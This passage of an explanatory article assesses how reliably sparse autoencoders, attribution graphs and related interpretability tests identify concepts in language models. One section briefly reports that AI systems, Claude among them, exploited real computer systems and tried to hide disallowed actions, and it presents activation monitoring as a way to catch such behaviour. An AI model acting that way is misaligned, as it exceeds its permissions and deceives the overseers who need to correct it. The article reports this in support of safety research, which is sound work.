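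SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for SAEs, includes RAVEL, for which it trains a mask that selects which latents to copy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports a cause score of 0.676 and a disentanglement score of 0.706 for a public SAE with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. These scores imply an isolation score of about 0.736.

A disentanglement score of 0.706 is less impressive than it looks because the baseline is about 0.5, not zero. An edit that changes nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, which average to 0.5. Copying the entire activation could score about the same because it changes every attribute. Even a score well above 0.5 doesn't show that SAE training found anything, since dictionaries with random directions can also do well on RAVEL.

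The isolation score also assumes that the model stores the attributes separately. If the model derives a city's language from its country, changing Lima's country to Egypt should also change its language from Spanish to Arabic. The edit would then lose points even though it targeted only the country. Researchers could check for this by adding the dependence to the causal model and counting "Arabic" as correct.

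Some known faults of SAEs should lower their scores on RAVEL. One is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. A latent for "South America" might be inactive on "Lima" because a latent for Lima already carries that information. Changing the continent would then require changing the Lima latent, which would also alter everything else it stores. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) adds a term to SAE training that reduces both absorption and splitting, the division of one concept among several latents. But these SAEs scored about the same on RAVEL as ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. Either these faults matter less for facts about cities than the example suggests, or RAVEL isn't sensitive enough to detect the improvement.

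### Testing the tests

The reliability study ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. RAVEL's disentanglement score, the average of its cause and isolation scores, had a standard deviation of only 0.001, while the cause score had one of 0.019. When the cause score rose between runs, the isolation score must therefore have fallen by almost exactly as much. The most likely reason is that training sometimes produces a mask that makes a stronger but less specific edit. The average is a fairly stable summary of this trade-off, but a single run is a poor measure of either cause or isolation alone. Two SAEs need to differ by 0.075 on cause before one run of each can distinguish them reliably, compared with 0.004 on disentanglement.

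The study also trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each with three training seeds. Only seven of the 34 measures could distinguish the variants with any confidence. Disentanglement was one of the seven, and four of the others measured reconstruction. A different variant had the highest cause score for each seed. Nobody can check RAVEL against a perfect SAE, because RAVEL needs a real language model.

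Two other SAEBench scores did badly when checked on synthetic data. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. It then deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It deletes the latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much more that probe's accuracy falls than the others'. Both scores measure effects on probes, so even a good result would not show that the language model uses the latents.

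At SCR's usual setting of ten deleted latents, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 deleted, SAEs that had recovered the true directions better tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. TPP scores at the usual setting had almost no correlation with recovery of the true directions. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when the test deleted 500 latents, which would mean that training makes SAEs worse. A likely reason is that a good SAE needs only one or a few latents for a concept, so always deleting 500 removes a lot of unrelated information.

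### Training a direction to pass the test

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a dictionary. It trains a direction so that interchange interventions along it produce the answers that the causal model predicts. For a direction r of length one, the edit is

h′ = h + (r·h_source − r·h)r

where h_source is the activation from the other input. This gives the activation the other run's value along r and leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged. If one direction isn't enough, DAS can train several perpendicular ones and add a term for each. The network's own weights stay fixed.

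The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) compares methods for locating the variables of a known causal model. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, and SAE latents did no better than the plain coordinates of the activations. This is a surprisingly poor result for SAEs, because there is little reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything. The result doesn't show that individual coordinates are meaningful, though, since a method that can select many of them at once may still cover the part of the space where the variable is.

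DAS has a large advantage in this comparison because it trains on the kind of edit that the benchmark scores, while an SAE learns its directions without any information about the task. But in a large activation space, this training may find a direction that produces the right answers even if the network doesn't compute the variable. Researchers also usually try many layers and token positions, which makes a lucky match more likely. Testing on new names, numbers or sentence types catches directions that work only on the training pairs. Restricting DAS to linear directions also matters, because a flexible enough nonlinear method could make almost any network appear to follow almost any causal model.

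An SAE can't tailor its directions to a hypothesis in this way, although a trained mask can tailor the choice of latents. Researchers may also adjust the training until the latents look as they expected. The bigger difficulty is that if no latent passes an interchange test, the model may lack the variable, or the SAE may have divided up the space in another way. The only way to find out with SAEs is to train another one, whereas DAS can test for the variable directly if someone can write down the causal model and collect suitable pairs.

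### SAEs against simpler ways of steering

Steering is a less demanding test than an interchange intervention, since the output only has to move towards a concept. Even so, SAEs have often steered less well than simpler methods. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs with probes, steering vectors, prompting and two "lens" methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. The logit lens here turns a whole activation into token scores. The researchers raised a token's score, then used an approximate inverse of the model's output matrix to convert the edited scores into a new activation. The tuned lens works similarly but first applies a learned linear map.

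The researchers used 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" With the SAEs and lenses, they raised the feature for a topic in proportion to the largest value in the activation's encoding. They then checked whether the model's text mentioned the topic, and another language model graded the text for coherence. Because the same multiplier has different effects in different methods, they compared methods at equal changes to the activation.

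The lenses steered better than SAEs and probes on simple, concrete topics, though results varied between topics and models. Editing activations also tended to make the text less coherent, and simple prompting did better overall. Bhalla and colleagues partly attribute the SAEs' results to wrong labels. For example, a latent labelled "Paris" that responds to something else will fail to steer text towards Paris, even if its direction is good.

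The set-up also put SAEs at a disadvantage in two ways. The experiment fed the model the SAE's edited reconstruction without adding back its reconstruction error, so this error could damage the text apart from any effect of the edit. The test also rewarded mentioning a topic, which a lens does almost by definition when it raises the score for the topic's word. A concept with no obvious word, such as sarcasm, might favour another method.

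Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with AxBench, the benchmark that Arad and colleagues later used to test their filter for choosing which latents to steer with. SAE steering did worse than both prompting and difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on text without a concept from the average on text with it.

CLaS-Bench (2026) tests whether steering can make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer in a chosen language while staying on topic. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for difference-in-means directions computed in the residual stream and 42.3 for those computed from SAE latents. Each method used the settings selected for it: layer 20 for the residual stream and layer 25 for the SAE, both at strength 5. The scores therefore compare two complete procedures, and some of the gap may come from the layer, because a later edit leaves the model fewer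 layers in which to turn "answer in French" into French words. The same strength also may not change the activation by the same amount in both methods. Running both at the same layer, with edits of equal size, would show how much of the gap is due to the SAE.

The main defence of SAEs is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas difference-in-means needs someone to name the concept and collect examples of it first. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable set of latents can support this kind of exploration even when supervised methods do better on a task defined in advance. For instance, a model might have learned to treat users differently when they mention a deadline. A researcher who noticed a latent for this could then collect examples and compute a better direction for controlling the behaviour.

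None of these steering benchmarks tests that defence, because they all begin with a list of concepts. In a fair test, researchers would plant behaviours that the investigators don't know about, then compare how many the investigators find with and without an SAE in the same amount of time. The researchers would also need to count false leads, since an SAE with thousands of latents gives investigators many chances to find something that only looks suspicious.

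### Circuits with error nodes

A claim about a circuit goes further than a claim about one variable because it covers how several variables affect one another. Marks and colleagues (2025) build sparse feature circuits, in which the nodes are SAE latents and the edges represent the effect of one latent on later ones. Researchers can choose nodes by estimating each latent's effect with gradients, much as Guo and colleagues did for single edits, and keeping the latents that matter most for a task.

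The reconstruction errors are also nodes, and their effects are estimated in the same way, which shows how much the SAE misses. Suppose the latents in a circuit reproduce 60 percent of a behaviour, and adding the error nodes raises this to 90 percent. Then a third of what the circuit reproduces depends on error vectors that nobody has interpreted.

Researchers still need to confirm the estimates with real edits and check the intermediate steps. If a circuit has a latent for "plural noun" feeding one for "plural verb", changing the noun latent should change the verb latent, and blocking that second change should remove much of the effect on the answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues want such dependencies tested before anyone calls the result a directed circuit. They also ask what the SAE adds over other units, which is a fair question because Arora and colleagues got similar results with neurons.

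### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs describe how a model arrived at its answer to one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built these graphs with cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder unit reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model, whose steps are easier to follow because only a few units are active at each token.

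The replacement model is fairly inaccurate when it runs by itself. The largest version built for an 18-layer research model had 10 million units, about 88 of them active per token. Its top prediction matched the original model's on 50 percent of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers kept only those on which the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80 percent.

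To study a single prompt, they therefore correct the replacement model by adding back each layer's error and holding the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Apart from each unit's activation threshold, every step is now linear, so they can calculate how much each unit contributes to each later one. These contributions add up to the later unit's input. For example, contributions of 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5 give an input of 3.0.

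The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Removing the least influential parts usually cuts the number of nodes about tenfold but loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar units by hand. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows units for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" leading to units that promote D, A and G in the right positions. These lead to units for "say DAG".

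The two models can agree exactly on one prompt without working the same way, because the error terms would make the outputs agree even if the units were meaningless. The graph is therefore a hypothesis, and Ameisen and colleagues test it by editing the original model. They usually set a group of units to the negative of its normal value and measure how the later groups and the answer change.

In the acronym example, inhibiting the units for a word also reduced the activity of the units for its initial. Inhibiting the units for either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced the activity of the units for "say DA", as the graph predicted.

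Researchers also tested the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59, which has one path that works out the last digit from 6 and 9 and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they inhibited the units for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as it should if the paths are separate. The 8 looks like the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the units for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not the new digit.

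### How well the graphs predict edits

Across many pairs of units, the graph's estimate of how strongly one unit influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier unit. A unit's influence on the answer through all paths in the graph predicted the effect of ablating it much better than its activation or its direct connection to the output did. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing experiments, though an individual edge can be wrong.

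The corrected replacement model as a whole does less well. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in it and in the original model, then compared the effects on later activations. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, so the replacement model already missed roughly 40 percent of the change by squared size. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and larger transcoders predicted the size of the later changes even less accurately than smaller ones. A long chain of steps in a graph is therefore less reliable than a short one, unless researchers have tested the intermediate links.

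Errors also take up a substantial part of many graphs. The replacement score measures the share of influence that passes from the prompt to the output entirely through interpretable units. In one example graph, it was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The completeness score, which gives partial credit to paths that include errors, was 0.80 and 0.78 respectively. The advantage of the cross-layer design in this example was therefore mostly in paths without errors.

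The cross-layer design may shorten those paths by leaving out steps that the model takes. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a graph made with separate transcoders had a chain of seven "Copenhagen" units, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with units in the first layer, because one unit can write to all later layers. It also hid a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" units strengthened each other. If the original model uses the chain and the loop, the shorter graph is easier to read but less faithful.

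Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In the graph for the acronym prompt, the word "National" has almost no influence, and the researchers suspect that it mainly directs attention. Their test edits also hold attention patterns fixed, so the edits can't reveal this kind of mistake.

Two other choices make the edits' effects easier to see but their size hard to interpret. The researchers set units to negative values, which puts the model in a state it never reaches on real text. For each group in the acronym example, they also chose the range of layers where the edit reduced the answer's score most. Copying values from similar prompts, over a range of layers fixed beforehand, would be closer to an interchange intervention and would test the proposed paths more strictly.

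### A change of priorities at Anthropic

In a 2025 companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues applied attribution graphs to nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At that time, the team's main long-term aim was to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that this was no longer the team's primary focus. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying what models do at other levels of abstraction.

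Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. The team wants to monitor activations directly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour. Claude and other AI systems have also exploited real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators need to find out what a model was representing during these incidents and which parts of the context led to them.

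A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

These decisions reflect what the teams think is most useful, so they are weak evidence about whether latents are real. But they change how complete a dictionary has to be. An investigator who wants to know whether a model recognised that it was attacking a real company needs one variable that passes its tests on transcripts like the one under investigation. That variable could come from a dictionary that misses most of the model's other features, or it could be a direction trained on labelled examples.

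## Random controls and repeated training

Passing a test is weak evidence for an SAE if a meaningless dictionary would also pass. To check this, researchers run the same test on something that should fail, such as an SAE with random directions or a language model with random weights. They can also train an SAE twice from different random starting weights and check whether the same latents appear both times.

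### Freezing parts of the SAE at random values

After their synthetic tests, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on residual-stream activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three versions whose training was restricted. The frozen-decoder version keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value, so training can change only when each latent is active and how strongly. The frozen-encoder version keeps the encoder directions random and trains only the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, training can change the decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees.

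These baselines nearly match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini describes a latent, and a separate copy uses the description to tell texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, then measures how well a classifier can detect the concept from that latent alone. The editing score is the average of RAVEL's cause and isolation scores.

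The headline scores come from different baselines, with the frozen decoder scoring 0.69 on probing and the soft-frozen decoder scoring 0.73 on editing. The table gives the separate scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
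| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on single-latent probing, and an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5 on RAVEL, so the margin above 0.5 matters more than the score itself. The trained SAE's margin is about 0.22 on both tests. The SAE with a frozen decoder reaches 87 percent of that margin on probing but only a quarter of it on RAVEL. The SAE with a frozen encoder reaches a little under two-thirds on each. Only the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on RAVEL.

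The frozen decoder in the table also uses some information from the data, because its random directions have the same covariance as real activations. With uniformly random directions, it scored 0.67 on probing and 0.56 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88 on interpretability, while only about 30 percent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

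A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start equals 0.8 times the start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction, which training can set freely. A latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that it started at right angles to. The best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has essentially no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction. Their calculation rules out close matches, but latents can still point partly towards features, so the soft-frozen decoder isn't really a random control.

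Tighter limits keep the decoder directions closer to their random starting values. With a required cosine similarity of 0.95, which leaves a learned part of only 0.31, the editing score was still 0.68 and the probing score 0.64. Small adjustments to random directions are evidently enough to reach these scores. There was a hint of this in ordinary training, where one SAE's explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 percent of the training steps, against a final 0.86, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved.

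At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, the editing test hardly worked for any SAE. The trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. All of these scores are close to the score for changing nothing, so we can learn little about SAEs from the tie.

Across the three layers, the trained SAEs beat the baselines by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. With three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons are too imprecise to show that the baselines are equally good.

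### Are the SAEs or the scores at fault?

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. This seems right, because if a random dictionary does well on a test, a trained SAE's good score on that test is weak evidence that it learned the right directions, but it isn't evidence that it learned the wrong ones.

The tests are easy to pass partly because they select latents after the fact. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will track a given concept by chance. RAVEL also trains a mask over the latents. Suppose adding the vector v to the activation would make the model place Lima in Egypt. The mask can produce the same answer without a latent along v, by selecting a set of latents whose changes add up to something close to v. The edit does change the model's answer, but much of that success may come from training the mask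 rather than from the latents themselves.

Perhaps trained SAEs learn concepts in groups of latents, which a test of one latent would miss. The table gives some support for this, because the gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline grows from 0.029 with one latent to 0.052 with five. The gap grows in five of the six combinations of SAE design and layer. But Korznikov and colleagues point out that the baselines stay fairly close even with five latents, and that people usually label, steer and ablate latents one at a time. If only groups of latents had a meaning, most labels for single latents would be unreliable.

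### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than the SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. In another, they randomised those too. They also tested Pythia's weights from before training.

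One control, which should fail, used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so "dog" no longer had a consistent vector.

They trained TopK SAEs on all of these models and had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents from each SAE. Then they measured how well each description identified the tokens on which its latent was active. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In small models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. The randomised models were also much closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of reconstruction.

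An untrained network can produce such latents because it still treats the same token similarly each time. Suppose the input is a sum of feature directions, x = Dz, where z holds the features' strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Only the directions have changed, so the strengths are as sparse as before. An SAE could therefore find a latent for "papers" in a model that has never learned anything about papers. Heap and colleagues' toy experiments suggest that random layers with nonlinear functions may also make activations sparser, though they don't know whether preserving sparsity or adding it matters more in a transformer.

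The latents did differ in how many distinct tokens activated them. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy:

H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of a latent's activation on token t across its strongest examples. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. In trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers. In randomised models, it was generally lower, and latents didn't become more complex in later layers. For example, one latent in a randomised model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The trained model also had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

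This control applies to descriptions and reconstruction, not to tests of how an SAE affects a model's behaviour. An untrained model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE, so Heap and colleagues consider the loss-recovered score meaningful only for the trained model. They claim only that high average description scores can't show that SAEs on trained models find more than a random network contains, not that these SAEs find nothing more.

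### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that every interpretability claim needs this kind of control. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. If there were no real effects, 1,000 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about 50 false positives.

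Correcting for the number of tests fixes that error, but researchers can still mistake information in the input for something the model has learned to compute. A simple probe on a language model with random weights can predict better than chance whether a film review is positive. The activations still depend on the words in the review, so the probe may have found information about sentiment, but the model hasn't learned to compute it. It is therefore useful to compare a result with what the same method finds in a system that lacks the mechanism in question.

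Which control to use depends on the claim. A fully randomised network tests whether training matters at all, while a network with one randomised block tests whether the result depends on that block. Other options include partly trained models, shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. Frozen SAEs instead test whether it matters that the SAE learned its directions.

If a researcher applies a method to B control systems and b of them score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

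p = (b + 1)/(B + 1)

With 20 controls, p falls below 0.05 only if the real system beats them all. Training 20 frozen SAEs would take about 240 hours on one GPU at the speed Korznikov and colleagues report. Controls that rotate activations or shuffle labels need far less compute.

Beating a control rules out only the explanation that the control tests. A latent may do much better than a random direction and still belong to just one of several dictionaries that fit the activations equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability and describes it as a deeper problem than false discoveries, because collecting more of the same data doesn't solve it.

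### Training the same SAE twice

Researchers can see the problem directly by retraining an SAE with a different seed. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the MLP at layer 6 of Pythia 160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

The researchers paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. Only about 53 percent of latents met this standard, which isn't very strict, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

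Frequently active latents were more likely to be shared, though some had no counterpart. When EleutherAI trained a third SAE, the fraction of the first SAE's latents with no counterpart in either of the others fell from 47 to 35 percent. A significant number of the unshared latents had good descriptions, so a readable latent can easily be absent from the next training run.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found a much smaller overlap in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of latents were shared between seeds. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Yet TopK SAEs recovered the most features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests.

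Latents that only one of two SAEs learns may still represent real features. If a model has a million features and each SAE has room for 32,768, the two could learn different subsets. In the simplest version of this explanation, wider SAEs should overlap more because each covers more of the model's features, but EleutherAI found that they overlap less. The explanation could still hold if wider SAEs use their extra latents for rare features, which may be far more numerous than common ones.

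### Agreement takes longer than reconstruction

Some of the disagreement may come from stopping training too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, presented at ICML 2026, Liu took each decoder direction in one SAE, found its closest match in an SAE trained from a different seed, and averaged the cosine similarities. Two random dictionaries also get a positive score, because with enough random directions some will be fairly close by chance. Liu therefore compared every score with the one expected for random dictionaries.

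For two SAEs trained on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data). At that point, the SAEs agreed no better than random dictionaries would. Their agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random score. Perfect agreement would be about 3.3 times the random score.

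Liu found the same delay in three Pythia models. In Pythia 410M, SAEs of very different widths all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random score with enough training, although the wider ones had seemed less stable at first. Low overlap between seeds can therefore mean that training was too short, even if the reconstruction loss has stopped falling.

High agreement can mislead too, when it is a side effect of the training procedure. In one experiment, restarting dead latents raised agreement to 0.89 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of SAEs trained without restarts.

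*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves how many samples are enough to guarantee that only one dictionary fits, provided the data are sparse combinations of a fixed set of directions. The proof doesn't establish whether a learning algorithm will find that dictionary. SAE training can stop at many different local optima, which is EleutherAI's basic explanation for the disagreement. The SAE loss can also favour a different dictionary from the true one.

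### The latent that misses "short"

Splitting is the milder way an SAE's latents can depart from a concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In one of them, the concept "starts with L" had two latents, one for tokens starting with a capital L and one for those starting with a lower-case l. Both latents are sensible, but an experimenter who knows about only the capital-L latent will test only part of the concept, because ablating it won't affect how the model spells "lamp".

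Absorption, where a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs, is harder to notice. At layer 3 of Gemma, latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most of these tokens but not on "short", although the model can spell "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead.

Chanin and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and ablated latents at the word's token, keeping the reconstruction error. They measured the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. For the word "short", ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect.

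Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S-words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Once this component was removed from latent 1085, ablating the latent no longer had a large effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" information, which the SAE had stored in the latent for "short".

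Absorption makes ablation results misleading. Ablating latent 6510 on "short" changes nothing because the latent is already at zero, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use a first-letter feature there. Ablating latent 1085 damages the spelling, which could mislead the experimenter into thinking that the model spells "short" from the word's identity alone.

### Why the training loss favours absorption

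Suppose "starts with S" and the word "short" have directions s and q, which are orthogonal unit vectors. Ignoring everything else in the activation, "short" produces s + q, while other S-words produce s.

An SAE with one latent along s and another along q needs both to represent "short", each at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A second SAE keeps the latent along s but replaces the one along q with a latent along (s + q)/√2. That latent alone can represent "short" at strength 1.41, so the L1 penalty is 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the second uses fewer active latents and has a lower loss.

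The encoder can do this by having the "starts with S" latent take the dot product of the activation with s − q, which gives 1 for other S-words and 0 for "short". The latent's decoder direction is still exactly s, so it would pass a recovery test with a cosine similarity of 1, and steering with it would add exactly the right feature, even though it would never detect the S in "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four made-up features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the latent for the more specific one. Many concepts form hierarchies like this, such as dogs and animals.

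They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. The count also stops at layer 17 of Gemma, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

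A probe trained on labelled words can reveal the gaps. The experimenter can then ablate the absorbing latents along with the main one, or remove the probe's direction from the activation. Absorption may also explain part of the disagreement between seeds. One SAE might absorb "starts with S" into its latent for "short" and another into its latent for "snow", with almost the same loss. EleutherAI suspects that something like this happened in its SAEs.

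### Concepts that lie on a curve

Each concept discussed so far has had one direction, even if the SAE misplaced it, but some concepts seem to need more. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues also found curved arrangements for colours, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. The curve therefore seems to affect what the model does, at least for the concepts they tested.

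Many dictionaries can represent a circle equally well. Suppose the model represents a colour's hue as the point (cos θ, sin θ). Because latents can't be negative, one SAE might use four, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Another might use the same directions rotated by 45 degrees. Both reconstruct every hue exactly with at most two active latents. If all hues are equally common, they also have the same average L1 penalty, so their training loss is the same. Yet each latent's closest match in the other SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.71.

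Ablation gives different results in the two SAEs. At θ = 45 degrees, the first SAE has two active latents, each at 0.71. Deleting the one along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.71), which points towards a different hue. The second SAE has a single active latent, and deleting it leaves no hue. Both edits are valid, but the effect of ablating "the hue latent" depends on which SAE the experimenter used.

Steering with one latent also moves the point off the circle. Starting from (0, 1) and adding 2 units along (1, 0) gives (2, 1), which is 2.24 units from the centre, while every real hue is 1 unit away. To move around the circle, the experimenter has to raise one latent while lowering another.

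Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a curve. It captures the curve if a small, fixed group of latents represents all of it, and tiles the curve if different latents cover different stretches. They trained five kinds of SAE on Llama and found a mixture of the two, with many partly redundant latents covering each curve. On the curve for years, most SAEs had some latents that tracked the final digit and were active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

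This makes it hard to find the latents that belong together. Latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, so comparing decoder directions would separate them. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active together and which avoid each other, using the Ising model from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often the latent is active overall. Two latents tend to be active together if Jᵢⱼ is large and positive, and tend not to be if it is large and negative. Either can indicate that they belong to the same curve. The method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias that the researchers already knew about, and a new group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers call the method a workaround because latents that respond to several things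 make the pattern less clear.

They think curves could explain both the disagreement between seeds and the poor results of steering with single latents. The argument is plausible, but they didn't test whether the latents that differ between seeds lie on curves, and absorption can cause disagreement without any curve. A finely tiled circle also wouldn't produce much disagreement by EleutherAI's measure. If eight latents are spaced 45 degrees apart, each is within 22.5 degrees of a latent in any other such tiling, which gives a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. For curves to explain most of the mismatch, the tilings would have to be coarser or the concepts would have to take up more dimensions. Researchers could test whether groups of unshared latents from two seeds span the same subspace.

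### Does the dictionary have to be unique?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. On this view, it matters little that training with a different seed gives a different dictionary, as long as each dictionary can be used to predict correctly what the model will do.

An error-preserving edit moves the activation along a latent's decoder direction. The model's response is a fact about the model, even if the next SAE has no latent in that direction. Both hue dictionaries can also describe the same move from 0 to 45 degrees and predict the same change in the model's answer, although each does so by changing a different pair of latents.

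But adding a random direction to an activation also has a definite, measurable effect. A latent is more useful than a random direction only if people can use it to predict effects they haven't yet measured. The label "starts with S" implies that ablating latent 6510 will make the model worse at spelling S-words. This prediction fails for "short", and researchers would have to test many more words to know how often it holds. They should then label the latents of a frozen SAE in the same way and compare how often the two SAEs' predictions come true.

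*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts this in general terms by treating an explanation e as a simplified model that answers causal questions about the network. The quality of the explanation is its average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e gives to q)

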